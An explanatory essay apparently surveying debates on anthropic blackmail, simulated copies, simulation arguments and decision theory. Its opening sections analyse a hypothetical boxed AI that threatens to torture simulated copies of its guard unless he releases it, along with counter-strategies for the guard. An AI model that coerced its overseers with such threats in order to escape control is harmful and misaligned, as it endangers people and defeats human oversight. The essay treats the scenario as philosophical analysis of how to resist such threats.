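Suppose that a successful threat is worth 90 units to the AI, and that a failed one costs it 10 because the guard resets it. If y is the probability that the guard gives in, the threat pays off on average if

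90 × y > 10 × (1 − y)

This is true whenever y is more than 10 percent, so it makes sense to threaten a guard who has a 20 percent chance of giving in, but not one who never gives in.

One reply to Yudkowsky was that the AI could simulate people very like him who do not press the button. Threatening them would not put Yudkowsky in danger, but it could still cause a great deal of suffering. An AI might also misjudge a guard, or threaten him in case he gives in. A guard who receives the message knows that his policy has failed to prevent it. Causal theory then tells him to ignore the policy's value as a deterrent, unless refusing will discourage later threats. Someone who chooses policies rather than individual acts will still refuse, because a policy he drops once threatened would not have deterred anyone.

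Another commenter raised the case of an AI that commits first to threatening everyone, whatever policy they have adopted, and punishing everyone who refuses. The guard's resolve to refuse can't deter this AI. When he refuses, it punishes the copies, and both sides end up worse off than if it had made no threat. On this view, whoever makes a commitment known first has the advantage.

The guard could avoid this by refusing to examine the AI's proof that it has committed itself. The AI could then commit itself to punishing guards who won't look. But a guard who hasn't looked needs some other reason to believe in this second commitment, and one participant asked why he would try to find one, since he is better off if the AI can't commit itself. This gives him a reason not to investigate, but it doesn't help if he already knows that the AI will punish him whether or not he looks. He then has to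 justify refusing to give in by the consequences, and with eight billion lives at stake he may be able to.

The commenters also wanted a rule that allows mutually beneficial bargains. One proposed ignoring all blackmail while accepting offers that benefit both sides, but admitted he didn't know how to derive this rule. Another pointed out that the same offer can be either blackmail or a mutually beneficial bargain. If an AI tortures people because it enjoys it, and offers to stop in return for something it wants more, the deal may leave everyone better off. But if it started the torture only to get something for stopping, agreeing to the deal rewards the tactic. Dave therefore needs to know what the AI would have done if nobody had been willing to make a deal.

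### The race to make copies

Elga is not entirely comfortable with his conclusion that Dr. Evil should surrender, because both sides could manipulate the odds. Before the letter arrives, Dr. Evil could fill his battlestation with brains in vats that share his state of mind, each of which will be tortured if it surrenders. Suppose he makes 300. When he reads the letter, he gives a probability of 300/302, or about 99 percent, to being one of those brains and 1/302 to being the Force's duplicate, so he should refuse to surrender. If the defence works, none of the brains is tortured, because none of them surrenders.

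The Force can answer by making thousands of brains that will suffer if they *don't* surrender. If it makes 5,000, Dr. Evil should think it about 94 percent likely that he is one of them, and he should surrender. But Dr. Evil could in turn have made millions of brains himself. Elga is uneasy that the fate of the Earth should depend on a "brain race".

A referee objected that Dr. Evil knows about the 300 brains only because he remembers making them, so if he trusts that memory, he should also trust that he is their maker and not one of them. Elga replies that he can trust his memories as a record of what Dr. Evil did without trusting that he is Dr. Evil.

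The race has this effect only on someone who fears for himself. If Dr. Evil were a fanatic who wanted the Earth destroyed whatever happened to him or his duplicates, the number of brains would not affect his choice.

A reader discussing Armstrong's scenario in 2010 proposed a similar defence for Dave. Dave should resolve that if humanity ever creates a friendly superintelligence, he will ask it to spend a significant part of a galaxy's resources running copies of him in his present situation. It would reward every copy who refuses with a surprise party and then a blissful life. The boxed AI could not run as many copies on its limited hardware. The reader noted that this would not reassure people who care far more about avoiding suffering than about gaining happiness.

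Dave would also have to believe that the plan might succeed. If he gives it only a one in a million chance of producing 10^15 copies, the expected number is still a billion, a thousand times as many as the AI is running. Under SIA, that makes the defence effective. Under SSA with the narrow reference class, the plan's chance of success stays at one in a million, so it barely helps. The AI could use the same method by resolving to run its own copies later if it ever escapes in some other way. The outcome would then depend on guesses about who will control the most computers in the distant future.

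Like the lottery trick in *The Anthropic Trilemma*, protective copies are supposed to improve a person's prospects by adding people who are better off. *Duplication versus probability* questions the probabilities behind this idea. It describes a lever that creates one copy of you and, five seconds later, a million more. As long as the copies can't tell their positions apart, they think the same thoughts and are a single agent for all practical purposes. On this view, Dr. Evil can decide what he wants all the brains to do without calculating which one he is likely to be.

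### Rewards from simulators

Promises raise the same questions as threats. Bostrom points out that if nobody can be sure of living at the fundamental level of reality, everyone has to consider that simulators may reward or punish them, perhaps for their moral conduct. Even the unsimulated civilisation would then have a reason to behave well, which would give everyone else a further reason to do so.

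Bostrom thinks that being simulated would have few practical implications, because we can best learn how simulators have arranged our world by studying it in the usual way. Hanson, an economist, disagreed. New Scientist (2002) quotes Bostrom as calling anyone who changed their life over the simulation argument "a mad loony", and reports Hanson's advice to do whatever will keep the simulators from deleting you.

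Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, argues that our decisions should reflect a weighted average of the worlds we might be in. He imagines that someone in the future has ordered a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium in order to attend as a guest. The simulation might last only one night and contain nothing beyond the building. A simulated guest who knew this would have no reason to save for retirement or give money to people in Ethiopia, who wouldn't exist. We don't know anything so specific, but if Hanson is right that many simulations are small and short, we have some reason to live more for today and care less about distant people. He also recommends being entertaining and keeping famous people interested, in case the simulators are playing those famous people.

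*How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* weighs simulated copies against the effects the original's choices may have on the far future. If someone makes the same choice once outside any simulation and many times in short simulations, helping a neighbour today does good every time, but a choice that would help people in a million years does so only where the world lasts that long. Hanson's advice to care less about other people doesn't follow for neighbours whom the simulators have made conscious.

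### Building an afterlife

In 2015, a contributor to an online forum proposed that people should work towards simulations in which everyone has a long and happy afterlife. The simulated people would live in a world like ours without knowing that it was simulated, and after death they would continue in a better part of the same simulation. Because they would be new individuals, the proposal avoids the doubts about whether rescue by copying helps the original. The contributor hoped that this work would also comfort the people doing it, because a civilisation that had done the same might have created us.

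Whether someone should take comfort in her own efforts depends on a dispute about Newcomb's problem. A highly reliable predictor offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. It has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Evidential decision theorists would take only the closed box, since people who do so almost always become rich. Causal decision theorists would take both, since the choice can't change what is already in the boxes. Similarly, an evidential theorist can regard her own donation to the project as a sign that she will have an afterlife. A causal theorist will say that the donation can't affect what her simulators, if she has any, have already planned.

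The proposal also includes an argument for causal theorists. If many people in our world want to build such simulations, this is evidence that people elsewhere have wanted to and have succeeded. In an example with invented figures, a person's credence that she is simulated rises to 1 percent when she hears Bostrom's argument, 4 percent when a large movement forms, and 50 percent when humanity turns the simulations on. The author leaves open whether the movement could make an afterlife more likely or only make people more confident of one.

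One sceptical reader doubted that the movement could raise the probability above a vanishingly small level. Another argued that if long simulated afterlives were common, we would more probably find ourselves in one already. This objection works only if our reference class includes people who know that they are in an afterlife. A further problem with the proposal is that any civilisation at the fundamental level would spend resources on simulated afterlives and get none itself. Someone who chooses a policy for people at every level might accept that, because everyone in the simulations would benefit.

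### Do threats and promises cancel out?

We can easily imagine an opposite for any of these threats or promises. Simulators might reward kindness or cruelty, and if one AI could torture guards who refuse, another could torture guards who give in. Hal Finney counted 21 "ifs" in an early version of Hanson's essay and complained, in a message that Hanson (2001) answered, that such speculations depend heavily on what the simulators want. In another exchange with Hanson, Mark Walker observed that if simulators want to study people who don't know they are simulated, we should act as if we were not simulated. Hanson accepts in his essay that the possibility of being simulated can guide us only to the extent that the possible simulations push us in the same direction on average.

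Exact cancellation would be a coincidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a ten in ten million chance that simulators reward generosity with a million happy years, and a nine in ten million chance that they reward selfishness in the same way. Generosity then gains her a tenth of a year on average, or about five weeks. If the reward is a trillion years, it gains her 100,000 years. But she can hardly defend such a small difference between the two probabilities. If she has a range of credences instead, as Weatherson recommends, some may favour generosity and others selfishness, and she can reasonably go back to her ordinary reasons for being generous. Someone who insists on exact credences has to act on the tiny difference, however arbitrary it is.

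Dave's position is less symmetrical because he has received a threat and only imagined its opposite, so he can't dismiss the threat just because an AI with the opposite aims is conceivable. But refusing and giving in also differ as policies, because giving in is what makes threats worth making. An AI could face the same kind of uncertainty, since it might suspect that it is simulated too and wonder what its simulators reward.

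Wei Dai has changed his mind about how much weight to give simulated copies. In 2010 he thought that a person might reasonably act mostly as if only the original existed, because the original's decisions could have the most far-reaching consequences. About fifteen years later, he wrote that he had come to consider his influence through copies in simulations about as important as his influence in unsimulated universes. He gave four reasons:

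- There are probably universes with vastly more computing power than ours, so more simulations may contain him than he had thought. (In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, he had already suggested that such universes might be simulating ours.)
- Simulators may have many motives besides an interest in their ancestors, including entertainment, altruism and curiosity about aliens.
- He has been fortunate in ways that seem more likely if he is in a simulation.
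- Humanity is handling the development of AI badly, which makes it less valuable to try to influence the unsimulated world.

He now writes partly for possible simulators, hoping that some of them will take an interest in his ideas even if people here ignore them. When another forum member asked what had convinced him that the richer universes exist, he said it was only his best guess.
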